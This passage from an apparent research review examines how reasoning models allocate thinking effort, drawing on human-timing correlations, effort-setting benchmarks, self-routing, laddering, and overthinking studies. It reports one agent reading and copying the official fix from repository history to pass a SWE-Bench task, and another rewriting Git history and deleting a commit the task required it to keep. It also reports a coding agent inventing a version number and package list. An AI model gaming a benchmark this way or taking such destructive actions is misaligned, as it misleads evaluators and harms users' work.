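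The seven tasks ranged from arithmetic to the ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid becomes another and applies the same change to a new grid. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, reused the other six and give these figures:

| Task | Participants | Human accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
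| Arithmetic in numerals | 60 for both arithmetic tasks | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Arithmetic in words | as above | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Syllogisms | 24 | 84.6% | 100.0% |
| Logical consistency | 84 | 83.9% | 100.0% |
| Relational reasoning | 310 | 72.1% | 94.2% |
| Intuitive reasoning | 58 | 81.6% | 88.9% |

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found that, within a task, the problems that took people longer also drew longer traces from DeepSeek-R1, with an average correlation of 0.57. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average human time and average trace length was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and the model, and the ARC puzzles took the most. Five other open models gave similar results. Nobody had trained the models to match human timing.

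The 0.97 correlation is weaker evidence than the 0.57, because it rests on seven points that range from simple sums to grid puzzles, and almost any solver would find the grid puzzles more work. The 0.57 means that difficulty for humans accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length within a typical task, so the models' effort is far from random.

Neither figure measures whether the models think for the right length of time. A correlation does not change if every trace becomes ten times longer. A model could write 900 tokens for 2 plus 3 and 90,000 for a hard problem and still correlate perfectly with human timing. De Varda and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that models rank problems sensibly. It is compatible with the evidence for overthinking, most of which concerns the total number of tokens.

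The ranking holds up on at least one less formal task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* used 160 short stories with the middle missing. For each story, the task was to choose the likelier of two explanations for how the beginning led to the end. Seven open reasoning models judged all the stories, and 120 people judged 40 each. A syllogism's form can reveal how hard it is, and a model might have learned to write more for the harder forms, but these stories have no such markers. After adjustment for text length, the correlations between the time people took and the number of tokens the models used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55.

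People and models also found the same stories difficult. People were right 48.7% of the time on stories that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on stories that at least three quarters got right. But DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, also matched human timing to some degree, at 0.20. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not reliably higher, so reasoning training may not be what produces the match.

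### The dispute over the correlation

Three letters in 2026 challenged de Varda and colleagues, who replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange, and Hu was one of the critics.

Marin Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike for entirely different reasons, as a bird and a car might. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were reporting a regularity that needs explaining. They defend it at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which describes what a system achieves and how much effort it uses, without specifying the steps it takes. This reply is enough for the question of whether models allocate thought sensibly, because a model can put more work into harder problems without thinking like a person.

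Yueqing Hu objected that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that shapes what the model writes next without recording the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a stronger challenge, research in which removing half of the reasoning steps barely affected a model's performance. De Varda and colleagues answered that a trace can measure effort without being a faithful record of it, just as what people say while solving a problem is an imperfect record of their thinking. That seems right for a correlation, but it offers less reassurance about whether the effort was useful.

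The most direct challenge was an experiment by Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026). In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, they varied how much OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned on six of the tasks, using its low, medium and high settings and also removing the reasoning trace entirely. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, which takes people longer. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models have learned from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions, and simply reproduce that pattern.

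Saturation explains part of this result. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 94% and 100% on five of the six tasks, and if gpt-oss-120b did about as well, more reasoning could hardly have raised its scores. The settings are also a weak test. Hu and Wang ran gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss model at all three levels and found that trace length on arithmetic hardly differed between low and high. They conclude that the setting caps trace length, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its effort. This also weakens their finding that the match with human timing stays the same at every setting, because a setting that barely changes the traces can't change the match much.

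Neither point explains why accuracy held up without the trace. Unless the model worked through the problems in its visible answer instead, the reasoning was mostly unnecessary on those five tasks. This is wasteful overthinking, and the only argument for a smaller gap that still applies to it is that the waste used little compute.

On the sums, though, the evidence favours de Varda and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues compared 12 problems. Hu and Wang used 168 and compared harder and easier versions in four ways: subtraction against addition, carrying against not carrying, three numbers against two, and two digits against one. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Carrying slowed people reliably when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and gpt-oss-120b's trace lengths showed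 the same pattern, which a fixed template for "arithmetic problem" would not produce. De Varda and colleagues attribute the long traces for trivial sums to a minimum amount of text that models write for anything.

Distilled models fit human timing much less well, and many studies of overthinking have used them. Hu, Peng and colleagues tested six that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces instead of through reinforcement learning. Their average correlation with human time was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for R1 and 0.53 for the same models before distillation. The researchers conclude that distilled models copy the length of R1's reasoning without learning when to use it. One of the six is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Zhang and colleagues stopped early with a probe, so its wasted tokens may be due more to learning by imitation than to a problem with reasoning models in general.

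### What happens once a problem proves hard

Two solvers can agree on which problems are hard and still behave differently when they get stuck. One might give up after a minute while the other continues for an hour. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, distinguishes "difficulty registration", which means taking longer on harder problems, from "deliberation allocation", which means how a solver distributes further work once it has run into difficulty. De Varda and colleagues measured only registration, so Wang reanalysed their public data to study allocation.

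The data cover six open reasoning models from 2025, all now superseded. Wang used the ARC puzzles, the intuitive problems and the relational problems, but left out arithmetic because the models got almost everything right. On the ARC puzzles, models with enough scored attempts tended to write longer traces for puzzles that took people longer, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.30.

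Comparing all failed attempts with all successful ones would be misleading, because hard puzzles both take longer and produce more failures. Wang therefore compared attempts at the same puzzle, using the regression

$$\log t_i=\alpha+\beta c_i+\beta_{\mathrm{LRM}}\,(c_i\times \mathrm{LRM}_i)+\delta_{\mathrm{agent}}+\gamma_{\mathrm{item}}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here *t* is the length of an attempt, in seconds for a person and tokens for a model. *c* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and LRM is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. γ accounts for how long each puzzle tends to take, and δ accounts for differences in typical length between solvers. β measures how much longer people's successful attempts are than their failed ones, and β_LRM measures how far models depart from that pattern.

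On the ARC puzzles this last coefficient was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means the ratio of successful to failed attempt length was about half as large for models as for people. When Wang analysed the two groups separately, people's successful attempts were about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones.

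The results for all three tasks are below. A positive number in the first two columns means that successful attempts were longer.

| Task | People alone | Models alone | Models relative to people, analysed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

Intuitive reasoning follows the ARC pattern, although the human figure for it could be due to chance. In relational reasoning, which does not follow that pattern, an analysis of the models alone found that their successful attempts were longer than their failures, as people's were. But when Wang analysed people and models together on the 58 problems they shared, the models' figure changed from +0.31 to −0.50.

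The change comes from how each analysis estimates a problem's difficulty. The separate analysis uses the models' own traces, while the joint one relies mostly on human attempts, about 20,000 of them. If some problems are harder for models than for people, the joint analysis will not fully correct for that, and the models' failures will look too long. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task, too few to show which figure is better.

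In all three tasks, each model attempted each problem only once, so no model both solved and failed the same puzzle. The models' figures therefore come from comparing different models, for example DeepSeek-R1 solving a puzzle in a fairly short trace while QwQ-32B fails it in a long one, and don't show that any one model writes more when it is going to fail. Single attempts are also noisy. In the study of abductive reasoning, researchers had to average between 8 and 19 runs per problem before the correlation with human time stabilized. The models also failed most of the ARC puzzles. QwQ got 380 of 400 wrong, so its pattern of success is based on 20 puzzles.

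The human figures also have weaknesses. The data don't identify participants, so longer successful attempts may come from abler or more diligent people. *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, an eye-tracking study of similar puzzles, found that people with higher reasoning ability spent proportionally more of their time studying the problem. Some of the extra time on ARC also goes to filling in the answer grid cell by cell. Adjusting for the number of edits roughly halved the human figure, from 0.24 to 0.13. Wang reads the remaining pattern as selective persistence, in which people drop some attempts early and keep working on others. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits and the slowest quarter 79.

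Studies of other kinds of model also found that successful attempts tended to be shorter. *How AI agents search* reports that search agents' correct answers mostly came with shorter and less repetitive traces, though the effects were small and not universal. Wang tested no closed models, but in *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, OpenAI's closed model o3 took a median of 2.0 seconds on surgery questions it got right and 2.5 seconds on those it got wrong. That comparison doesn't adjust for question difficulty, which could explain the whole difference.

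Wang's result can fit the smaller-gap view, even though long failures look like poor judgment about when to quit. Any search that ends when it succeeds will tend to have longer failures than successes. Someone looking for their keys stops when they find them, and otherwise goes on until they give up. A model doesn't get bored or tired, and if its tokens are cheap, it has good reason to give up later than a person would. On this reading, models and people might judge their chances equally well and differ only in how much reason they have to avoid another minute of work.

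The content of the failed traces makes that reading less convincing. Failed traces on ARC contained more hedging words, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful traces of the same length, and those on the relational problems contained more repetition. Repetition is unlikely to produce a new idea, even if it takes little compute. Still, a model might repeat itself several times and then find the answer, and the data include only one outcome for each model and puzzle.

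Wang proposes an experiment to decide between the two readings. Researchers would run the same model on the same puzzle many times, randomly assign each run a token budget, and collect an answer when the budget ran out. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the extra successes would justify the long failures. If accuracy levelled off while the traces kept growing, the models would be working past the point where more work helped.

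## Can a model choose the right amount of thought before it starts?

Running a model on the same task at every effort setting shows how much the extra effort helps. Researchers can also test the model's judgement by giving it only the task description, having it pick a setting, and comparing its pick with the results at each one. Companies would like self-routing, in which the model picks its own setting, to work because users would no longer have to choose one.

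Each of the four views can explain a poor result. On Herd's view, models lack the kind of skill needed to choose how hard to think. The view that models have useful information but don't act on it rests mostly on signals that appear during the work, and a model has none of these before it starts. On the incentive view, models are trained to obey an effort setting but not to choose one. On the smaller-gap view, people might choose no better, because a task's description often doesn't reveal how hard it is. Good choices would therefore be more informative than bad ones, and would count most against Herd's view.

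### Eight models at every setting

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. All eight date from 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Two of the four tests, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA's science questions, need only a single answer to each question. In the other two, the model works as an agent over many steps. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks to carry out on a computer's command line. The researchers also used 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which the agent resolves reported issues in real software projects.

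More effort usually raised the average score. The table gives the percentage solved at low effort and at the highest setting tested, for the six models that have a low setting and complete results:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.7 → 99.7 | 91.0 → 93.1 | 76.4 → 82.0 | 59.1 → 59.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.7 → 97.0 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 65.2 → 74.2 | 50.0 → 61.4 |
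| GPT-5.6-luna | 75.7 → 96.7 | 81.8 → 90.0 | 49.4 → 70.8 | 47.7 → 56.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.3 → 97.3 | 78.8 → 90.0 | 57.3 → 75.3 | 56.8 → 50.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.7 → 90.7 | 84.2 → 94.3 | 77.5 → 73.0 | 54.5 → 70.5 |
| Inkling | 77.7 → 94.3 | 65.3 → 87.9 | 31.5 → 37.1 | 25.0 → 54.5 |

The corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro closes a shortcut that agents had used in the original.

These averages don't show that models sometimes fail tasks at a higher setting that they solved at a lower one. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five Terminal-Bench tasks that it had failed at high effort, but it failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each of the eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between its lowest and highest settings. On GPQA, Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts at five questions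 that it had solved at low.

These losses may reflect chance rather than harmful overthinking, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once at each setting. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at either of two settings. With one run at each, the task will appear "lost" at the higher setting a quarter of the time, even though the extra effort did no harm. In the GPT-5.6-sol example, 13 tasks changed result. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

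Sun and colleagues checked this with DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks whose developers had released four runs per setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained 7 when it went from high to extra-high effort, and GPT-5.6-sol lost 3 and gained 2. But they found that such reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they do not claim that effort lowered the model's odds on any particular task. Still, a user who gets one run cannot count on the higher setting to solve everything that the lower one would have.

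### The price of effort on easy tasks

The results on cost are much firmer. For each model and test, Sun and colleagues picked out the tasks that the model solved at every effort setting, so extra effort could not have improved the success rate. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The cost on Terminal-Bench rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6-sol and three times for Claude Sonnet 5 between low and extra-high effort. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

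Longer reasoning traces account for only part of this. An agent calls the model again after every action, and each call processes the whole history so far. If every call adds the same amount of text *a* to the history, then *n* calls process

$$a(1+2+\dots+n)=\frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the text to process. GPT-5.6-sol averaged about 15 calls per task at low effort and 28 at extra-high. The formula predicts that its charges for input text would rise about 3.4 times, and they actually rose from $0.17 to $0.60, or 3.5 times.

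Turning reasoning off does not reliably save money. In one agent test, on the tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6-luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much. Turning reasoning off does not always give the weakest results either. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench tasks without reasoning, the same share as at extra-high effort and 18 percentage points more than at low effort. A model that picks its own setting therefore can't assume that a higher setting will always cost more and perform better.

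As in the example of 2 plus 3, the user's waiting time can cost more than the tokens. When Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, GPT-5.6-sol's cost rose from $1.24 to $4.62. This assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent works, which is too pessimistic for long tasks.

### What the agents did with the extra effort

The repositories in the original SWE-Bench Pro include history from after each issue was reported, which contains the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read the official fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high. In one case at extra-high effort, the model wrote its own repair, then searched the history, found the official fix, copied it over its own file, and confirmed that the two matched exactly. With reasoning off, the same model solved that task using only the issue and the code, for $0.19 instead of $1.00.

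After Sun and colleagues removed the history and blocked most internet access, GPT-5.6-sol scored 59.1% at both low and extra-high effort. On the original version, it had scored 77.3% at extra-high effort, an apparent gain of 16 points over low effort. The other seven models also scored lower at their top setting without the shortcut, but Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Inkling still gained at least 16 points from low effort to the top. With 44 tasks, each task accounts for more than two points, so small differences between settings mean little.

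Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to label the steps in each run, and it found more verification in all eight models on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. This was true both for tasks that a model solved at its lowest and highest settings and for tasks that it failed at both. But checking does not help if the agent checks the wrong thing. On a Terminal-Bench task about removing secrets from a code repository, GLM-5.2 verified more at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history, deleting a commit that the task required it to keep. Its run at a lower setting passed.

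### Self-routing

For the self-routing test, the model received a description of the task and its working conditions, and a list of settings from least to most thinking. The prompt explained that longer thinking costs money and takes time, and that it often makes the difference on hard tasks but does not help on easy ones. The model was instructed to choose the lowest setting that would still let it solve the task, and to reply with only that choice.

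The models' choices had no consistent advantage over picking settings at random, either in tasks solved or in cost. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, for example, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of tasks with both its own choices and random ones, and its own choices cost 3.1% less. The models did worse than Herd's account would suggest. Herd thinks that models often have metacognitive abilities but fail to use them unprompted, but here they were explicitly prompted to judge effort.

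Choosing a setting is hard because the model has to find the tasks where more effort changes the result. GPT-5.6-sol solved about 76% of Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort and about 13% only at extra-high effort. It failed the remaining 11% or so at both settings. A model that ranked all the tasks perfectly by difficulty could still waste effort on those it can't solve at either setting. This may be why GLM 5.1 ranked programming problems very well in the planning experiment, while the models in this test could not pick useful settings.

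Luck also limits what any chooser could achieve. Some of those rescued tasks probably succeeded only because a second run went better by chance, which nobody could have predicted from any description. Sun and colleagues compare self-routing with an "oracle" that looks at the recorded results and picks the setting that worked with the least compute. If a model has a 50% chance of success at each of five settings, the oracle will find a success 97% of the time, while a real chooser can do no better than 50%. Much of the gap between self-routing and the oracle could therefore be due to luck.

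The test also gave the models little information or time to think. They normally made the choice at low effort, without explaining it or opening any files. About 12,000 of these choices cost $44 in total, less than half a cent each, so a model could have spent several times as long deciding and still saved money whenever it avoided an unnecessary top-effort run. The prompt also didn't state what a solved task was worth, which is needed to calculate the value of more computation. The result shows that a quick guess from the description is a poor way to set effort, but not that a model would choose badly after examining the files for a minute.

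### Retrying after a failure

An alternative is to start at the lowest reasoning setting, check the result with something outside the model, and retry at the highest setting only if the check fails. Sun and colleagues call this naïve laddering. Compared with always using the highest setting, it matched or improved the success rate for every model on every test. The median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, laddering was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its costs fell by 30.5%, but DeepSeek-V4 Flash's costs rose by 88.3%.

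The improvement in success was guaranteed by the way the researchers calculated it. They combined runs they already had, counting a task as solved if either the low run or the top run passed, so laddering could never solve fewer tasks than the top run alone. The cost result could have gone either way. Let *p* be the chance that the low run succeeds, and let *C* with a subscript be the cost of a run at each setting. Laddering is cheaper when

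$$C_{\text{low}}+(1-p)\,C_{\text{top}}<C_{\text{top}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{low}}}{C_{\text{top}}}$$

If a low-effort run uses a third as much compute as a top-effort run, trying it first saves compute only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. In practice, the success rate must be somewhat higher, because the tasks that need a second run are harder and tend to use more compute than average.

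Laddering also allows a second attempt, which would help at any setting. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues used the DeepSWE runs to compare three ways of using up to two attempts. Each entry gives the tasks solved and the average cost per task. GLM-5.2 has no low setting, so "low" refers to its high setting and "top" to its max setting.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top |
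|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two attempts at the top setting always solved the most tasks, but whether they are worth the price depends on the model. For GPT-5.6-luna, starting at the top setting costs about 87 cents for each additional task solved, so a user should skip the low run, which almost never works. For GPT-5.6-sol, each additional task costs about $73, so starting low makes sense unless a solved task is worth more than that.

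Comparing laddering with self-routing is unfair because laddering uses the benchmark's own grader to tell whether an attempt failed. Using a grader is reasonable for software with a good set of tests. But for most mathematics problems, anyone who could reliably grade the answer would have little need for the model, and legal memos and travel plans have no automatic grader. Laddering's success shows how useful it is to know that an attempt failed, but not whether a model could detect the failure by monitoring its own work.

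### Starting small and expanding

Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, apply a similar idea to how much an agent reads before it acts. Their opening example is a request to replace one icon on a web page with another that the project already contains. A capable agent that had edited the same site many times might still spend several minutes rereading the icon library, the directory and the project's structure before it changed two lines. They measure such waste as

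$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{C_{\text{actual}}-C_{\min}}{C_{\min}}$$

where the minimum is the cost of the cheapest route that reliably succeeds. A score of 0 means no waste, and a score of 4 means that the agent spent five times what it needed to.

The E3 method has the agent estimate which files and steps a task needs, try the smallest plausible plan, and look further only if a check fails. In a test on 121 simulated edits, E3 and the most successful alternative both completed every edit, but E3 cost 85% less. E3 beat a tougher competitor, a method that retrieves files adaptively, by 16%.

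Despite the paper's title, this test provides no evidence about whether AI agents know when a task is simple. Yin and Feng simulated fixed policies, assumed the agent could make each edit, and state that they did not measure any deployed agent. They also ran a small trial on a real software library with GPT-4o, a now long-outdated model. GPT-4o read more than it needed to, but the excess was milder than in the simulation.

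The simulation is more useful as evidence about how good an initial estimate has to be. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions to remove the cues that their estimator relied on, E3 still completed every edit, because it looked further when a check failed. An agent can start with a rough, optimistic guess about effort if it will find out with little extra work when the guess was too low. With self-routing, the model gets no such correction, so success depends entirely on the first guess.

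### OpenAI's router

OpenAI put this kind of choice into a product used by hundreds of millions of people. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a system with a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on users' model switches, their preferences among responses, and measured correctness.

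The first two of those signals depend on users noticing a problem. Someone who believes a quick wrong answer won't switch models, and someone who waits through an unnecessary minute of reasoning can't tell that the fast model would have given the same answer. Sun and colleagues compare reasoning effort to car repairs and medical treatments, which economists call credence goods because the buyer can't judge, even afterwards, how much was necessary. A router that learns from users' reactions may therefore learn their preferences more readily than how much reasoning their questions need.

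Soon after the launch, users complained that the router was opaque and did not always pick the most capable model, and OpenAI added manual Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, The Decoder reported. The router did increase the use of reasoning, from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Even so, in December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and those on its cheapest plan, and made the fast model their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to expense. Reasoning costs more to provide and makes users wait, so the company had reasons to drop the router even if it was choosing well.

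Paying users kept automatic switching, but it became less prominent. By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, they chose an effort level from a menu that started at Instant, and a separate setting controlled whether Instant could switch to Medium when a question needed more reasoning. OpenAI had planned in 2025 to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. GPT-6 Sol, which reached paying users in October 2026, covers every level from Instant to Extra High, but the user still picks the level.

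The thinking time at each level can also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time in January 2026, because users preferred faster responses, and again in February. It also accidentally shortened the extended setting and took almost four weeks to restore it. Users who had learned which level suited a task would have had to relearn it, probably without knowing that anything had changed.

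### Adaptive thinking and the Claude Code dispute

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long, instead of using a fixed token budget. An effort setting influences this decision but doesn't determine it. Unlike self-routing, adaptive thinking lets an agent decide again at each step, after seeing the result of its last action.

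Adaptive thinking became the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 9 February. In early March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. Users began to complain that the agent had become careless, and one published an analysis claiming that its thinking had dropped by about 67% by late February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News that a recent change had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it, which had probably distorted the analysis. But he said that adaptive thinking and the lower default effort could both have affected how much the model thought.

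Another user then sent Cherny records of five sessions, all run at high effort, so the new default was not the cause. Cherny found that adaptive thinking seemed to be "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking until Anthropic had investigated.

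This is a rare example of underthinking in a leading model during ordinary use, and it is consistent with the model misjudging which steps needed thought. But the evidence comes from only a handful of one person's sessions. That user reported similar errors after switching adaptive thinking off, so the missing reasoning may not have caused the fabrications. Another user, however, reported that switching it off made a huge difference.

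In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three other changes and did not mention adaptive thinking. The first was the lower default effort. The second was a bug, live from 26 March to 10 April, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour, so the agent continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The third was an instruction to keep responses short, which lowered scores by 3% on one of Anthropic's tests. A model that has lost its earlier reasoning can look much like one that never reasoned, so the bug may have affected some of the sessions in which users blamed adaptive thinking.

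The default effort level is the part of the dispute most relevant to choosing effort in advance. Anthropic had lowered it to medium because Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users told the company that they would rather start with more capability and reduce effort for simple tasks, and on 7 April it reversed what it called "the wrong tradeoff". This supports the smaller-gap view's claim that people will accept some unnecessary thinking to avoid errors, at least when the work is programming. Yet most users had stayed on medium despite several notices explaining how to change it, and according to Fortune (2026), Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app or Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, could not change it at all.

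### Anthropic's current advice

Claude still decides for itself when to think. *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, says that no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request. Even at the maximum, an agent may skip it when a step only involves processing a tool's output. Developers can also add plain-language instructions, but these don't always work. Telling Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking at medium effort or above, so Anthropic recommends changing the effort setting for that message instead. Instructions are therefore an unreliable way to correct the model when it misjudges whether to think.

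Anthropic acknowledges that effort can be set too high or too low. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, Martin (2026) tells customers that too much effort can cause overthinking. With too little, the model may stop at the first search result and skip a check it would normally make, and the answer will still look finished. Martin also warns against standing instructions such as "verify twice", which recent models follow literally. In a customer-support test, this instruction made Claude Opus 5 look up every refund order a second time.

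The right effort setting depends heavily on the task. On the 50 hardest problems in a programming test called FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 solved 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per problem and 30.9% at maximum effort for $19.00. On the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5.1's score rose from about 53% at $0.30 per question to about 61% at $2.23. The last step up to maximum effort raised the cost by 46% but added only half a point, which is within the normal variation between runs. At that rate, each additional right answer cost roughly $140.

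Martin advises measuring performance on one's own tasks at several effort levels. If scores stay flat on a test that still has room for improvement, the model needs something other than more thinking. This method finds a good default for a category of work, such as refund requests, if the customer has examples with known answers. It can't identify an unusual refund request that needs ten times as much thought as the others, so the customer still depends on the model to notice it.

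## Does a model stop once it has the right answer?

Choosing an effort level doesn't determine when a model should stop on a particular question. To find out whether a model had the right answer earlier and then abandoned it, researchers need to know what it would have answered at each point in its reasoning, because the final response doesn't show this.

### Cutting a trace at several points

Researchers let the model write a full reasoning trace, then cut copies of the trace at several points. To each shortened copy they add a sentence that makes the model answer immediately, and they compare each answer with the answer key. The earliest cut that produces a right answer shows how much reasoning was enough.

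Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6. The right answer is 33. An invented trace might go like this:

| Step | Last line before the cut | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no reasoning) | 41 |
| 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4. | 41 |
| 2 | There are 16 multiples of 6. | 41 |
| 3 | The 8 multiples of 12 are in both lists. | 33 |
| 4 | 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | 33 |
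| 5 | But "or" might mean one and not both. | 25 |
| 6 | Then I take away 8 again, which gives 25. | 25 |

The model can answer correctly after step 3, but it changes its answer at step 5 and finishes with 25, which is harmful overthinking. If it had used steps 5 and 6 to check the sum and still finished with 33, those steps would have been merely wasteful.

After step 3 the model has not yet written 33, and its forced answer is right only because it does the last sum as it answers. Step 4 therefore counts as overthinking, although most people would consider it part of the solution. The model may also treat the change from 33 to 25 as the correction of an earlier mistake, just like the change from 41 to 33.

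### How often models lose a right answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, applied this method to five open models that reason about images and two that reason about text alone, all since replaced by newer models. They cut each trace before the first line and at every line break. At each cut they added "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer box. The results changed little when they repeated this on one model with different random seeds, another forcing sentence and another program for reading the answers.

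Models often kept reasoning needlessly after they could first answer correctly. Image models wrote an average of about 5 to 18 more lines after that point, depending on the model. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3 averaged 373 lines when about 30 would have been enough.

Harmful overthinking was less common. Among the image models, it occurred on 3.9% of all questions in a test about science diagrams and up to 23.3% in a hard set of visual mathematics problems. On GPQA's science questions, Qwen3 reached a right answer and then lost it 22.1% of the time, and InternS1, the other text model, did so 20.3% of the time. Both did so on 33.3% of AIME problems, but that rate is imprecise because the competition has only 30 problems.

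Stopping each trace at its first right answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that models are held back by their inability to stop at the right time. But this improvement equals the harmful rate by definition:

$$\text{accuracy with ideal stopping}=\text{actual accuracy}+\text{harmful rate}$$

Finding the ideal stopping point requires the answer key, so the figure does not show that the model could have known where to stop. GPQA questions have four options and Qwen3's traces averaged 126 lines, so a model that kept wavering between options would often select the right one at some point.

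Caldarella and colleagues reply that if luck explained the losses, they would be more common on multiple-choice questions. The image models' harmful rate was 11% on those questions and 24% on questions with free-form answers. This is a reasonable argument against pure luck, and AIME answers, which are whole numbers from 0 to 999, are also very hard to hit by chance. But a model can find the right answer without knowing that it is right, for example when it works out two candidate values and has no good reason to prefer the correct one.

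The researchers collected 4,842 traces that had lost a right answer and had another language model compare each full trace with its last correct cut to see what went wrong. Most losses came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. Arithmetic errors were not the most common type for any combination of image model and test. In a question about counting bricks, a model correctly answered six, then wrongly described one side of the picture and changed its answer to five. Asked what would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, a model correctly answered krill, but later changed its answer to herring even though it explained that herring would increase.

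These labels identify the faulty step better than they explain it. For example, the category of logical errors includes changing an answer without new evidence, which nearly restates that the model lost the right answer.

### Why stopping early does not solve the problem

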